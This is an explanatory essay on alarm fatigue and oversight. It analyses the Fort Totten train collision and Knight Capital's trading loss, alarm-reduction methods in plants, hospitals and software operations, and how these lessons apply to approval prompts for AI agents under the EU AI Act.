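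The EU AI Act leaves room for all of these approaches. It requires systems that it classes as high-risk, which would not normally include a coding agent on a developer's laptop, to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's output, watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. The Act doesn't require a person to approve each action, and an approval button may not meet these requirements if the people clicking it don't understand what they are approving. Mitchell and her co-authors complain in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the rules set out what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether anyone can realistically do it at every decision.

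## How did ignored alarms and untested changes lead to two disasters?

A train collision in Washington killed nine people in 2009, and 45 minutes of runaway trading cost the stockbroker Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. In both disasters, a routine upgrade set off a dangerous fault, and nobody ran a test that would have exposed it. Warnings followed, but they looked much like messages that had never needed a response.

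### The collision near Fort Totten

Shortly before five o'clock on Monday 22 June 2009, a train on Washington's Metrorail system stopped on a curve north of Fort Totten station. The train behind it was running automatically, with an operator in the cab to supervise. The control system sent the second train a command to stop, then 39 seconds later a command to accelerate to 55 mph. By the time the operator could see the stopped train, it was too late to brake. The trains collided at an estimated 44 mph or more, killing her and eight other people on her train.

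The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) traced the collision to a 738-foot stretch of track where the control system had stopped detecting trains.

Metrorail's tracks are divided into about 3,000 blocks, each with a circuit that detects whether a train is there. A transmitter at one end of the block sends a coded signal through the rails to a receiver at the other end. If the signal arrives with the right code and enough strength, it raises a relay (an electrically operated switch), and the block reads as vacant. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the signal away from the receiver, so the relay drops and the block reads as occupied.

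This design is safe against most faults. If the transmitter dies or a cable breaks, no signal arrives, so the block reads as occupied and trains stop unnecessarily. The dangerous error, in which an occupied block reads as vacant, can occur only if the receiver picks up a signal from somewhere other than the rails and accepts it as valid.

At Fort Totten, an amplifier in the transmitter was producing bursts of unwanted oscillation, which travelled to the receiver through the metal equipment rack in a control room at the station. Because the real signal drove the bursts, they had the same rhythm, and the receiver accepted them as genuine. The relay therefore stayed up even with a train on the block.

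The same fault stopped the first train. The control system sends speed commands only to blocks it detects as occupied, and a train that receives no command slows to a halt. This is normally a sensible precaution, but here it could stop a train in a block where the system couldn't detect it.

### Five days of missing trains

The fault became dangerous on 17 June, when a crew replaced an impedance bond, which connects the circuit to the rails. The new bond came from a different manufacturer and had slightly different electrical properties. The crew had to raise the transmitter's power from 30% to 55% before the empty block would read as vacant. That setting was within the equipment's normal range, but it made the stray signal strong enough to hold up the relay. In later tests the fault disappeared at both 30% and 60%, so it was bad luck that the crew had settled on 55%.

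Several technicians blamed the mix of parts from different manufacturers. The NTSB rejected this explanation because it found the same oscillation in circuits made entirely of the original manufacturer's parts.

The crew could see that the block was "bobbing", or flickering between occupied and vacant with no train on it. They replaced a circuit card, which didn't help, and stayed to watch the first two trains of the morning on their supervisor's instructions. The crew leader later said that the circuit had detected the first train, but the recorded data show that it hadn't. She reported the bobbing by telephone and the crew went off duty.

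Metrorail's maintenance centre opened a work order at 6:50 a.m., but nobody had acted on it by the time of the collision. The fault never appeared on the lists managers reviewed because it had no "incident ticket". Over the same days, maintenance staff completed nine other repair orders. The crew's supervisor told investigators that "the mentality now is move trains", and most of the completed work concerned faults that prevented controllers from setting a route for trains, which took priority.

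From 17 June, the block failed to detect almost every train. On the normal timetable, more than 1,000 trains passed through it before the collision. Each undetected train lost its speed commands and began to slow down, but its momentum carried it into the next block, where detection worked and the commands returned. Operators often lost speed commands briefly in ordinary traffic, and investigators found no record of any operator reporting it.

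A collision could happen only if a train was moving slowly enough to stop entirely within the block. The operator of the first train was driving manually and had slowed to about 25 mph because of another train ahead. When his commands disappeared, he assumed that train was the reason.

### Eight thousand alarms a week

Controllers in downtown Washington watched the trains on screens. Their software compared each block of track with its neighbours and raised an alarm when the pattern made no sense. A "failed occupied" alarm meant that a block read as occupied with no train nearby, and a "failed vacant" alarm meant that a block read as vacant when the readings around it implied that a train was there. Every week there were about 5,000 failed occupied alarms and 3,000 failed vacant alarms, or one alarm every 76 seconds on average. Most came from the same 100 or so circuits.

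One alarm indicates that a block wrongly reads as occupied, which delays trains. The other indicates that a block wrongly reads as vacant, which can hide a train from the one behind it. Metrorail classed both as minor because a bobbing circuit set off many alarms of both kinds. Someone had to acknowledge a major alarm and delete it by hand, but if nobody acknowledged a minor alarm within 60 seconds, the computer acknowledged and deleted it. A coloured icon still marked the faulty block on the screen, but it disappeared whenever the circuit seemed to be working.

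Bobbing circuits also made neighbouring blocks falsely read as occupied, which caused Metrorail's software to display trains that weren't there. It created and deleted more than 1,000 of these "ghost trains" a week. One of its rules for clearing them was to delete any train whose blocks had all read as vacant for 30 seconds, without raising an alarm. A real train that stopped in a faulty block would produce the same readings, so the software could delete it too.

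The NTSB concluded that so many alarms would have "thoroughly desensitized" the controllers, and that they could not have been expected to foresee the collision. The desensitization is plausible, but the investigators inferred it from the number of alarms. They also found it unclear what a controller was supposed to do about an alarm. Metrorail had decided in advance that these alarms could go unanswered, and the software cleared them whether or not anyone had looked at them.

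The controllers also had little to check an alarm against. Air traffic controllers can look at the radar and nurses can look at the patient, but the Metrorail screens showed train positions using data from the same track circuits that triggered the alarms, so a faulty circuit corrupted both the alarms and the positions on the screen.

The block began to bob in December 2007, after a crew replaced the bond at its other end. Metrorail opened a work order two months later and closed it in September 2008 with no record of what anyone had done, and the bobbing continued. For 18 months, alarms from this block came from a real fault that put nobody at risk. When the fault turned dangerous, the new alarms were of a kind that controllers had seen thousands of times, so they did not distinguish the dangerous fault from the harmless one. The red backup light in the first section had the same defect.

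Counting the alarms from each circuit might have revealed the change. The NTSB reports that the software would have raised an alarm each time the block gave a false reading. If every missed train set off one "failed vacant" alarm, the block produced about 1,000 in five days, while the 100 worst circuits averaged at most 30 each in a normal week. No single alarm stood out, but a daily list of the circuits with the most "failed vacant" alarms would probably have had this block at or near the top.

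### The test that few technicians knew about

Metrorail had come close to the same accident four years earlier. On 7 June 2005, a routing mistake caused a queue of trains in the tunnel between Foggy Bottom and Rosslyn stations. One train stopped in a 900-foot block that failed to detect it, and the control system signaled the next train to proceed. The second train's operator saw the stopped train and braked by hand, stopping about 50 feet short. The queue then moved up, the second train went undetected in the same block, and the operator of a third stopped about 20 feet short of it. An engineer working on a different fault happened to overhear someone mention the emergency braking and asked for the data.

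The engineers never established the cause, but they replaced the whole circuit at Rosslyn and learned that it could pass a test at its ends and still miss a train in the middle. Technicians test a track circuit by laying a shunt across the rails. The shunt has about the same electrical resistance as a train's wheels and axle, and the circuit passes if the relay drops. Instructions from 1982 called for one shunt, ten feet inside the transmitter end. Because of the Rosslyn finding, a bulletin in June 2005 told technicians to test the middle as well. Another, in October 2006, required tests at three positions after bonds from the second manufacturer were installed.

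After the collision, investigators placed a shunt at all three positions on the Fort Totten block. The block detected the shunt at the transmitter end, detected it only intermittently at the receiver end, and missed it completely in the middle. The old test therefore passed a block that was failing to detect nearly every train.

It had done just that days before the accident. A second crew did the block's routine quarterly check on 17 or 18 June (the NTSB gives both dates), using a single shunt at the transmitter end. They noticed the bobbing but thought the block was safe because it had passed. The leader of the crew that installed the bond said she had tested in three positions, out of personal preference. Investigators doubted that she had tested the middle, because the block consistently failed there when they tried it.

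Investigators interviewed five technicians and one supervisor, who had worked at Metrorail for an average of 15 years. None of them knew about the 2005 bulletin. The supervisor knew of the 2006 one but thought it applied only to a different type of bond. The official form still had boxes for tests at the two ends of a block but none for the middle. Metrorail required staff to sign for bulletins but kept the signatures for only two years, so it couldn't show who had received them.

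After Rosslyn, engineers had also written a program that searched the stored data for missing trains. It looked for any block that became vacant less than three seconds after the next block became occupied, since even a short train could not clear a block that quickly. They ran the program weekly for about a year, then handed it to the maintenance department and recommended running it monthly. A superintendent later found no records of the monthly checks.

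A monthly search would probably have missed the five days at Fort Totten, but it could well have exposed the wider problem. A block on the opposite track, just south of the station, had been failing to detect trains since December 2007, although technicians repeatedly adjusted it and recorded that it had passed its tests. Stored data for the Rosslyn block showed that it had failed intermittently as far back as 1988.

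The NTSB named two probable causes of the collision: the failure of the circuit equipment and Metrorail's failure to put the better test into general use. It included the flood of alarms in its findings, but not as a probable cause.

### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares in 2011 and 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the official account of the firm's loss. It is a settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American stock markets. Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

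Knight's loss began in a program that filled each customer's "parent" order by sending smaller "child" orders to the exchanges. In July 2012, Knight was updating this program for a new New York Stock Exchange scheme due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.

Programmers reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. The flag would start the new function on servers with the new code, but would still start Power Peg on any server without it.

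Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped when the order was full. In 2005, Knight moved this counting to an earlier point in the router's code and didn't retest Power Peg. Power Peg could no longer detect when an order was full, but this did no harm for seven years because nobody was using it.

Knight began installing the new code in stages on 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody noticed the mistake, and Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check the installation.

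The first sign of trouble on 1 August came at 8:01 a.m., when an internal system began responding to some customers' orders for early trading with automatic e-mails that reported the error "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 of them to a group of staff by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them as they came in.

The runaway trading came from other orders, which Knight had received before the market opened and intended for the opening auction. Flagged orders that reached the eighth server started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for each parent order, however many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's software recorded that the parent orders were filled, but it could not pass this on to the router. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to over 4 million trades, or about 19,000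 per order. Knight traded more than 397 million shares in 154 companies, buying about $3.5 billion more than it sold in 80 of the stocks and selling about $3.15 billion more than it bought in the other 74.

### How the response spread the fault

As soon as the market opened, senior staff at Knight noticed huge positions building up in one account. Among other things, the account held trades that the software couldn't match to an unfilled order. It had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced the limit. The monitoring program didn't display limits or raise alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff couldn't quickly work out where the positions came from.

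Knight had no procedures for when its technology staff should disconnect a faulty system from the market. The staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt at a fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly.

This made things worse because orders with the flag were still coming into the router, and without the new code the flag started Power Peg on those seven servers too. Going back to an earlier version of a program is safe only if that version can handle current inputs. In July, the old code did no harm on any server because few if any orders would have carried the flag, but by the morning of 1 August the flag was in use. The SEC doesn't say when the new code was removed or how much its removal added to the loss.

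Knight had a warning ten months earlier, in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data from a weekend disaster-recovery exercise after the market opened on Monday and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added a check of the test data to a checklist. The SEC criticised the firm for guarding against that exact problem without asking what else could send bad orders to the market.

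### The two failures compared

| | Fort Totten, 2009 | Knight Capital, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored alarm | "Failed vacant" alarms, which software deleted after 60 seconds | 97 e-mails, which staff generally didn't read |
| Missing success signal | Confirmation that a train had left the block before the block read as vacant | Confirmation that all eight servers had the new code, and a message to the router when an order was full |
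| Action repeated without limit | Sending trains into a block that kept losing them | Sending child orders for parent orders that were already full |
| Skipped test | A shunt in the middle of the block after the new bond went in | A retest of Power Peg in 2005, and a check of all eight servers in 2012 |

Knight never meant its e-mails to prompt action, so they were "ignored alarms" only loosely. They are poor evidence of alarm fatigue, because staff may never have treated them as warnings. Staff did respond to the growing account, which was hard to miss, but they couldn't tell what was causing the growth.

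The repeated action also caused harm differently in the two cases. At Knight, every extra trade could add to the loss. At Fort Totten, more than 1,000 trains passed through the block unharmed, though any of them could have stopped there. Neither system took account of what had already happened. Metrorail's software calculated speed commands from current readings alone, so it could clear a train to enter a block where another had just disappeared from those readings. Power Peg had lost its running count, so it kept treating an order as new after filling it thousands of times over.

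The Fort Totten circuit also shows that an explicit success signal does not always prevent silent failures. The circuit was supposed to report the block as vacant only after a coded signal had crossed the empty rails. It failed because something else could produce the same signal. The section on showing that a system is working returns to this problem.

### How much of this is hindsight?

John Allspaw, an engineer who specialises in running large websites, objects to reading the SEC's order as an explanation of what went wrong. In *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident*, a post on his blog Kitchen Soap, he argues that the regulator's task was to compare Knight's conduct with the rules, which it could do without finding out why anyone acted as they did. Statements such as "they failed to check" describe something that didn't happen. To prevent the next accident, investigators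 need to know why people's actual decisions made sense to them at the time, when they had conflicting goals and didn't know the outcome.

Allspaw also warns against judging decisions by their results. If Knight had lost only $1,000, the same precautions would look less careless. The SEC's rule calls for "reasonably designed" controls, and he suspects that controls count as reasonable until something goes wrong.

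His comments on the details are persuasive. Programmers rarely move a piece of code without a reason, but the order gives none for the 2005 change. Returning to the last version that worked is an ordinary response to trouble after an update, so it isn't surprising that Knight's staff tried it. Kitchen Soap makes a more general point about the e-mails: "Show me an outage, any outage, and I'll show you warning signs". Engineers everywhere receive alerts that they reasonably take for background noise. The SEC doesn't say how many such messages were sent on an ordinary morning, so we can't tell whether 97 was unusual.

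The objection is weaker against the account of the train collision. Allspaw notes that aviation has an investigator separate from its regulator, whereas Knight's industry had only a regulator. The NTSB is that investigator, and it tried to explain people's actions. For example, it concluded that the second train's operator had probably come to trust a system that stopped and restarted her train for good reasons every day. But it too relied on claims about what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

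Some of those claims are about equipment, and these are well supported. Investigators laid a shunt in the middle of the Fort Totten block, and the circuit failed to detect it. A technician who had done the same on 17 June would very probably have got the same result, whatever anyone was thinking at the time. Comparing Knight's eight servers would likewise have shown that one lacked the new code. These faults were detectable, although Allspaw is right that reviews and tests can't guarantee safety.

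Neither investigation showed that someone who read the alarms would have recognised the danger. The SEC claims only that Knight's e-mails offered a "potential opportunity" to fix the fault. A reader would have needed to know what Power Peg was, nine years after Knight stopped using it. Even someone who remembered might have found the message "Power Peg disabled" reassuring, because Knight did intend it to be disabled. The message would have alarmed only someone who realised that nothing should have been calling Power Peg with the new code in place.

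The fault at Fort Totten was hard to recognise even on site. The crew that installed the bond knew the circuit was misbehaving and stayed to see whether it would detect a train. By their leader's account, they watched the first train go through and believed the circuit had detected it. A controller downtown would have had to recognise the fault from a message that lasted a minute, among 8,000 others that week.

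## Does removing useless alarms restore attention?

Removing useless alarms seems to make people more responsive, but only a few small studies have measured their responses. Most studies have counted alarms instead, and they show that changing alarm settings can cut the number of alarms in an intensive care unit by a third. Each such change also carries some risk of silencing a real warning.

### Six ways to cut the number

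Suppose a clinic keeps vaccines in a cold room. The vaccines spoil above 8°C, and an alarm sounds when the air reaches 5°C. If the compressor fails, the room warms by one degree every ten minutes, so staff have 30 minutes to act after the alarm. On an ordinary day the alarm sounds 40 times because people open the door.

The simplest change is to widen the threshold. If the alarm sounds at 6°C instead, perhaps ten of the 40 door openings still set it off, but staff lose ten of their 30 minutes. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a review of intensive care studies, describes a similar change by Clemenson and Tellson, who adjusted heart rate and breathing rate limits by 15% and reported 43% fewer non-actionable alarms, with no loss of safety.

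A delay before the alarm sounds would suit the cold room better. If 36 of the 40 door openings warm the air for less than three minutes, a three-minute delay leaves four alarms a day and gives staff 27 minutes to respond. Delays work well when harmless events are short and real faults persist, which is often true of blood-oxygen alarms. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* cites alarm reductions of about 50% from a 15-second delay and 70% from a 19-second one.

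An alarm can also flicker when the temperature hovers around its limit. If readings alternate between 5.1°C and 4.9°C every minute, the alarm starts 30 times an hour. Engineers prevent this with a deadband, a gap between the level that starts an alarm and the level that ends it. An alarm that starts at 5°C and ends only at 4.5°C would sound once. But it would stay on for a while after the room has recovered, and a new fault during that time wouldn't set off a new alarm. IChemE uses a similar gap in its definition of an alarm flood, which begins at more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends only when the rate falls below five per ten minutes.

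Grouping alarms helps when one cause sets off many of them. A power cut might stop a compressor, a fan and ten other devices, each with its own alarm. Software with a record of which devices share a power supply can show a single alarm for the lost power and list the 12 devices beneath it. But one of the 12 may have failed for a different reason, and staff who expect them all to restart when the power returns could overlook it.

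Assigning priorities to alarms doesn't remove any, but it shows people which to deal with first. This works only if few alarms have a high priority. An operator at a plant with 200 alarms a day can attend to ten urgent ones first, but the label helps much less if 60 are urgent. In a student dissertation on industrial alarms, Hills found that high-priority alarms were five to six times as common as the standards allow.

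Finally, staff can suppress an alarm while the equipment is in a known state, such as maintenance. If the cold room warms to 6°C for 20 minutes during each of three daily defrosts, suppressing the alarm for those periods removes three alarms a day. If the compressor then fails to restart, the alarm sounds as soon as the 20 minutes are up, and staff still have another 20 minutes to save the vaccines. A suppression that someone switches on by hand and forgets is much more dangerous because the alarm won't sound for any later failure, so manual suppressions should end automatically.

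### Alarm rationalisation

Process plants use these techniques as part of a wider review called alarm rationalisation, in which a team checks whether each alarm is justified. The main guidance is EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of British equipment users, and the standards ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682. EEMUA published the guide's fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024), in November of that year.

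Chemical Processing's *Avoid the Domino Effect* says the team reviewing the alarms should include people from operations, process control, maintenance and safety. The team asks whether each alarm indicates an abnormal condition and whether an operator has to act on it. ISA, which publishes ISA-18.2, also expects the team to set the level at which the alarm sounds and its priority, and to determine the consequence of ignoring it and the action the operator should take.

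Each alarm needs a cause, a consequence, a response and enough time to respond. Two signals from the cold room show how this test works.

| Question | Temperature alarm | "Door open" alarm |
|---|---|---|
| What causes it? | Usually the compressor, once a delay has removed the door openings | Someone going in or out |
| What happens if nobody responds? | The vaccines spoil | Nothing, if the door closes again |
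| What should staff do? | Move the vaccines to a spare refrigerator | Nothing |
| How long do they have? | 27 minutes | – |

The door alarm fails the test and should become a log entry. An alarm for a door left open for ten minutes would pass, because someone needs to close it.

A plant can have many alarms to review. Chemical Processing notes that control systems often allow five or more alarms on a single measurement, such as "high", "very high" and "changing fast", when one may be enough.

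### How many alarms can one operator handle?

EEMUA 191 recommends that an operator receive an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in normal running, or 144 a day. It recommends no more than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. Figures in the Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) show how far plants were from these targets.

| | EEMUA target | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power | Other |
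|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 900 |
| Peak alarms in ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 | 180 |

Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes an account of an Esso site where operators normally faced 300 or 400 alarms a day, but investigators once counted 8,500 in a 12-hour shift.

Some research supports the limit for upsets, though it came after the guideline. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) describes an analysis of video recordings of operators handling upsets in a realistic simulator. Operators took about 49 seconds on average to respond to one alarm. Earlier work on mental workload suggested that people should be busy no more than 80% of the time available. Dividing 49 by 0.8 gives about 61 seconds per alarm, or roughly ten alarms in ten minutes.

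The same calculation doesn't explain the target for normal running, because responding to one alarm every ten minutes would take only about 8% of an operator's time. That target depends more on judgement. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, the recommended rates come largely from the practical experience of companies on the committees, and 12 alarms an hour is the most an operator can manage in the long term. No experiment has shown that attention declines at that rate.

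Reising and Montgomery also collected alarm records from 37 operator consoles, mainly in North America. About a third met the target for normal running, and another quarter had between one and two alarms every ten minutes, which EEMUA calls manageable. The companies admitted that their better consoles were over-represented, so these results show that the target can be met but not that it commonly is.

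Upsets were much harder to manage. Only two consoles came close to meeting the limit, and they may have had no serious upset during the study. On 24 of the 37 consoles, operators faced more than 100 alarms in ten minutes at least once. Removing a few badly set alarms won't prevent floods like these. Reising and Montgomery suggest alarm settings that change with the state of the plant, so that when a unit shuts down, for example, its low-flow alarms are turned off.

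The targets also don't account for a plant's size or complexity, as some of the companies complained. A plant can meet them by deleting useful alarms, or miss them because it has many real problems. Slaugenhaupt, in *From managing to optimizing alarms*, argues that good alarms depend on making the right choices, not on reaching a specific number. That seems right, but a number is still useful as a warning, because an operator with 2,000 alarms a day can't give each one much thought, however well chosen they are.

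### When to wake an engineer

Software companies apply a similar rule to pages, the alerts that interrupt an on-call engineer at any hour. Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) recommends three kinds of output from a monitoring system. A page means someone has to act now, a ticket means someone has to act within days, and everything else goes into a log. A page should also require some thought. If the right response is always to restart the same program, the company should automate the restart.

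Google's engineers estimated that a full response to an incident, including the write-up and any repairs, takes about six hours, so an engineer should handle at most two incidents in a 12-hour shift. The plant target allows 72 alarms per 12 hours. The difference is mostly due to how long each response takes, which is a good reason not to copy a limit from one industry to another.

Google's paging rule is stricter than rationalisation about routine responses. A plant may keep an alarm that calls for a routine action, such as opening a valve, whereas Google would automate that action. Engineers then get fewer but harder alerts, and less practice at the routine work they have to do when the automation fails.

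### Fewer alarms in hospitals

Hospitals have mostly tried changing their monitors' default settings. Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, did this in a 20-bed unit for heart and transplant patients. They changed limits, delays and volumes and switched off ten kinds of alarm, then trained the nurses to use the monitors. Alarms fell by a third, from 87.9 per patient per day in the ten weeks before the change to 59.2 in the ten weeks after.

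About nine-tenths of the drop came from alarms the hospital had switched off, most of which reported patterns of extra heartbeats. To compensate, the hospital lowered the limit for a remaining alarm that counted extra heartbeats, from ten a minute to six. That alarm then sounded more often, but the added protection justified the increase. Averaging blood-oxygen readings over ten seconds should have cut oxygen alarms, but they rose slightly, from 9.6 to 10.0 per patient per day. Results from one hospital's delay settings don't carry over to every other hospital.

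The nurses barely noticed the improvement. Of the 39 nurses, 24 completed surveys both before and after, and on each question at most six of them changed their view. This may be because they still heard 59 alarms per patient per day. Blood-pressure alarms had hardly decreased and now made up 57% of the total.

Sowan and colleagues had no comparison unit, and the ward had moved to a new building with new monitors less than three months earlier. They also found that the technician had missed one monitor when making the change, which caused only 130 extra alarms.

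The best-designed trial tested a different approach, in which staff discuss individual patients. In *Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms* (2018), Bonafide, Localio and colleagues randomly assigned four of eight wards at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia to the new routine, while the other four carried on as before. On weekdays, researchers gave the nurse in charge a sheet showing up to four patients with the most alarms in the past four hours. Doctors and nurses then discussed how to reduce those patients' alarms at the ward's daily safety meeting, or huddle.

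The wards as a whole showed no benefit. From the first 16 weeks to the last 16, alarms rose by six per patient per day on the wards with huddles and by eight on the others. The difference of two could easily be due to chance.

Individual patients do seem to have benefited. In the day after a huddle, alarms fell by 135 per day for children whose alarms staff had discussed, compared with 38 for similar children whose alarms they hadn't. Alarms fell even in the second group because patients chosen on a bad day usually have a better one next, with or without any intervention. The remaining difference of 97 is probably a real effect, because alarms fell most for children whose monitoring staff had changed. Children whose alarms staff discussed without changing their monitoring did about as well as those on the comparison wards. But the children discussed weren't chosen at random, so this comparison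 is weaker than the one between wards.

The two results fit together because huddles reached fewer than one patient per ward per day. Bonafide and colleagues give the example of a ward with 20 patients and 1,200 alarms a day. If staff discuss an average of 0.85 patients a day and change the monitoring of 60% of them, and each change prevents 119 alarms, the ward has 61 fewer alarms a day, a 5% reduction. New patients with many alarms can easily cancel that out.

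The most common change, 32% of those agreed, was to stop monitoring the child altogether. Many children had needed a monitor when they arrived but had since recovered. Another 24% of the changes limited monitoring to times when the child was asleep or unsupervised, and only 5% lengthened the alarm delay. No child whose alarms staff had discussed had a cardiac or respiratory arrest, and none of the 26 calls to the hospital's emergency team was related to the changes. These results are reassuring, but a few hundred children are too few to rule out a rare harm.

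Bonafide and colleagues recommend starting with alarm defaults and delays, then using huddles for the patients who still have many alarms. A new default applies to every patient at all times. Asking nurses to adjust each monitor themselves is less reliable, partly because those with the most alarms may have the least time to do it. Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018), in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*, point out that competing demands and alarm fatigue may stop nurses from making these adjustments.

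### Do people respond better afterwards?

*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, an Iranian study, measured how staff responded to the remaining alarms, which Sowan's project and the huddle trial did not. Researchers watched 60 intensive care nurses for 100 hours, trained them to prevent and adjust alarms, and watched them for another 100 hours. False alarms fell from 552 to 255, and the share of alarms that nurses dealt with effectively rose from 38.9% to 46.9%.

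The patients may have changed too. The researchers counted 142 true alarms before the training and 267 after it, and better settings shouldn't nearly double the number of real problems. Either the patients were sicker in the second period or the observers classified alarms differently. Training could also have improved responses on its own. Even at face value, the gain is modest. Effective responses rose by only eight percentage points, while the share of true alarms rose from about 20% to 51%.

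Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues (2018) ran a more controlled test in *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*. They put 30 nurses and nursing assistants in a simulated ward with three dummy patients and other tasks, such as phoning the pharmacy. Half faced 18 alarms, of which eight needed action and ten were useless. The other half faced the same eight and only three of the useless ones. The first group dealt with 68.9% of its 18 alarms, and the second dealt with 86.7% of its 11.

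This may be partly arithmetic rather than restored attention. Someone who dealt with all eight important alarms and about four of the ten useless ones would score 69%. With only three useless alarms on the list, someone who dealt with all eight important ones and one or two of the useless ones would score about 87%. Both would have handled every important alarm. The error rate is better evidence of restored attention. Of the alarms they dealt with, participants handled 9.5% incorrectly when there were 18 alarms and 2.6% when there were 11.

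Some studies measure how fatigued nurses say they feel rather than how quickly they respond to alarms. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites work by Bi and colleagues in which alarm fatigue fell after training that included individual alarm settings. That is good for the nurses, but it doesn't necessarily mean they respond faster.

For their review *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026) found 13 relevant publications from 2019 to 2025, five of which were themselves reviews. They concluded that direct evidence of better patient safety was limited and that it was uncertain whether improvements last. A trial would probably need many hospitals to show that fewer alarms prevent deaths, because deaths from missed alarms are rare.

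The laboratory experiments are a stronger reason to expect a benefit, because people in them responded more often when more of the alarms were true. A hospital that removes false alarms raises the share that are true. But nurses already sort alarms by what they know about the patient, so they may gain less than the students in the experiments, who had only the alarms to judge by.

American hospitals have to manage their alarms even without firm evidence about deaths. The Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), in force since January 2026, require each hospital to identify its most important alarms, partly by asking which ones add needlessly to noise and fatigue. Each hospital must also have written rules on suitable settings, on who may change an alarm or turn it off, and on checking that alarms work. The goals set no limit on the number of alarms and no target for response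 times. They replaced the previous safety goals but introduced no new requirements, according to OR Manager's *Joint Commission releases National Performance Goal briefs* (2025).

### Showing how likely an alarm is to be true

Designers can mark an alarm as doubtful instead of silencing it. In 1988, Robert Sorkin and colleagues tested this by using colours or spoken words to tell people how likely a problem was while they worked on a tracking task. They concluded that such graded alarms can help people divide their attention without necessarily adding to their load.

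For example, a graded alarm on the health check from the earlier calculation could use the loose and strict thresholds at once. Over 100,000 runs, it would produce these results.

| Grade | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red: passes the strict threshold | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Yellow: passes only the loose threshold | 9 | 899 | 1% |

The engineer can answer red alarms at once and leave yellow ones until there is time. The record still includes every fault the loose check detects, nine of which a strict check alone would miss. But at ten minutes per check, going through all the yellow alarms would take about 151 hours, or 17 hours for each fault found. Most engineers would stop looking, and grading would then be little better than the strict threshold, except that it keeps a record someone could use later.

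Software can also estimate from the circumstances how likely an alarm is to be false. Fernandes, Miles and Lucena (2020), in *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information*, designed a program that labels hospital alarms with such an estimate. It considers the sensor's battery, the age and placement of the electrodes, and whether the patient has left the bed or changed position. All four factors count equally, so the label is a rough score rather than a measured probability. Movement would also raise the score of a real alarm for a patient who has collapsed beside the bed. Fernandes and colleagues tested the program on four patients in a simulated unit, so it is unknown how nurses would use the labels.

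A machine-learning filter can learn such weights from thousands of past alarms, but the result depends on how people labelled them. If an alarm is labelled non-actionable whenever nurses ignored it, the filter will learn to suppress the alarms that tired nurses missed. Developers need labels from people who examined what was wrong with the patient, as the four nurse scientists in San Francisco did, and this kind of labelling is slow.

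### When the trade is worth making

Every filter either delays some real alarms or loses them. The gain has to come from people answering more of the rest. Suppose a filter reduces the number of faults that raise an alarm from *D₁* to *D₂*, while the share of true alarms that people answer rises from *r₁* to *r₂*. More faults get attention if:

r₂ ÷ r₁ > D₁ ÷ D₂

For the strict health check, *D₁* is 99 and *D₂* is 90, so the response rate has to rise by a tenth. An engineer who used to answer half of the true alarms would need to answer at least 55%, which is plausible, but one who already answered 95% could not improve enough, because they would need to answer more than 100%. Filters that lose real faults therefore make sense only where people already ignore many alarms. Air traffic controllers, who seemed not to miss true alerts, would gain little from such a filter.

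The formula treats all faults as equal, so it doesn't suit an alarm for a rare disaster. Even a well-managed alarm gives limited protection against such a disaster, because it relies on someone responding. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* describes a basic class of safety alarm that is credited with reducing a risk by a factor of up to ten, provided the operator responds correctly. If that isn't enough, the plant needs stronger protection, such as an automatic shutdown, before anyone discusses the alarm's threshold.

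Alarms that nobody could act on, such as those from the monitor on a recovered child, are the easiest to remove because nothing is lost. Filtering an alarm that is occasionally real is reasonable if another alarm would catch the same fault later and still leave time to act, as with the lower limit for extra heartbeats in Sowan's unit. Someone should also review the suppressed alarms periodically. Metrorail's rule for clearing "ghost trains" must have seemed a sensible way to reduce clutter, but it could also delete a real train.

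### Fewer approval prompts for AI agents

The questions used to review a plant's alarms also apply to an agent's approval prompts. A request to read a file in the project folder usually has no harmful consequence, so it shouldn't interrupt anyone. A request to delete a customer database has an obvious one, and the person can respond by refusing. For many other requests, the person can't tell from the command what it would do. To answer those sensibly, they need better information or a limit on what the agent can reach.

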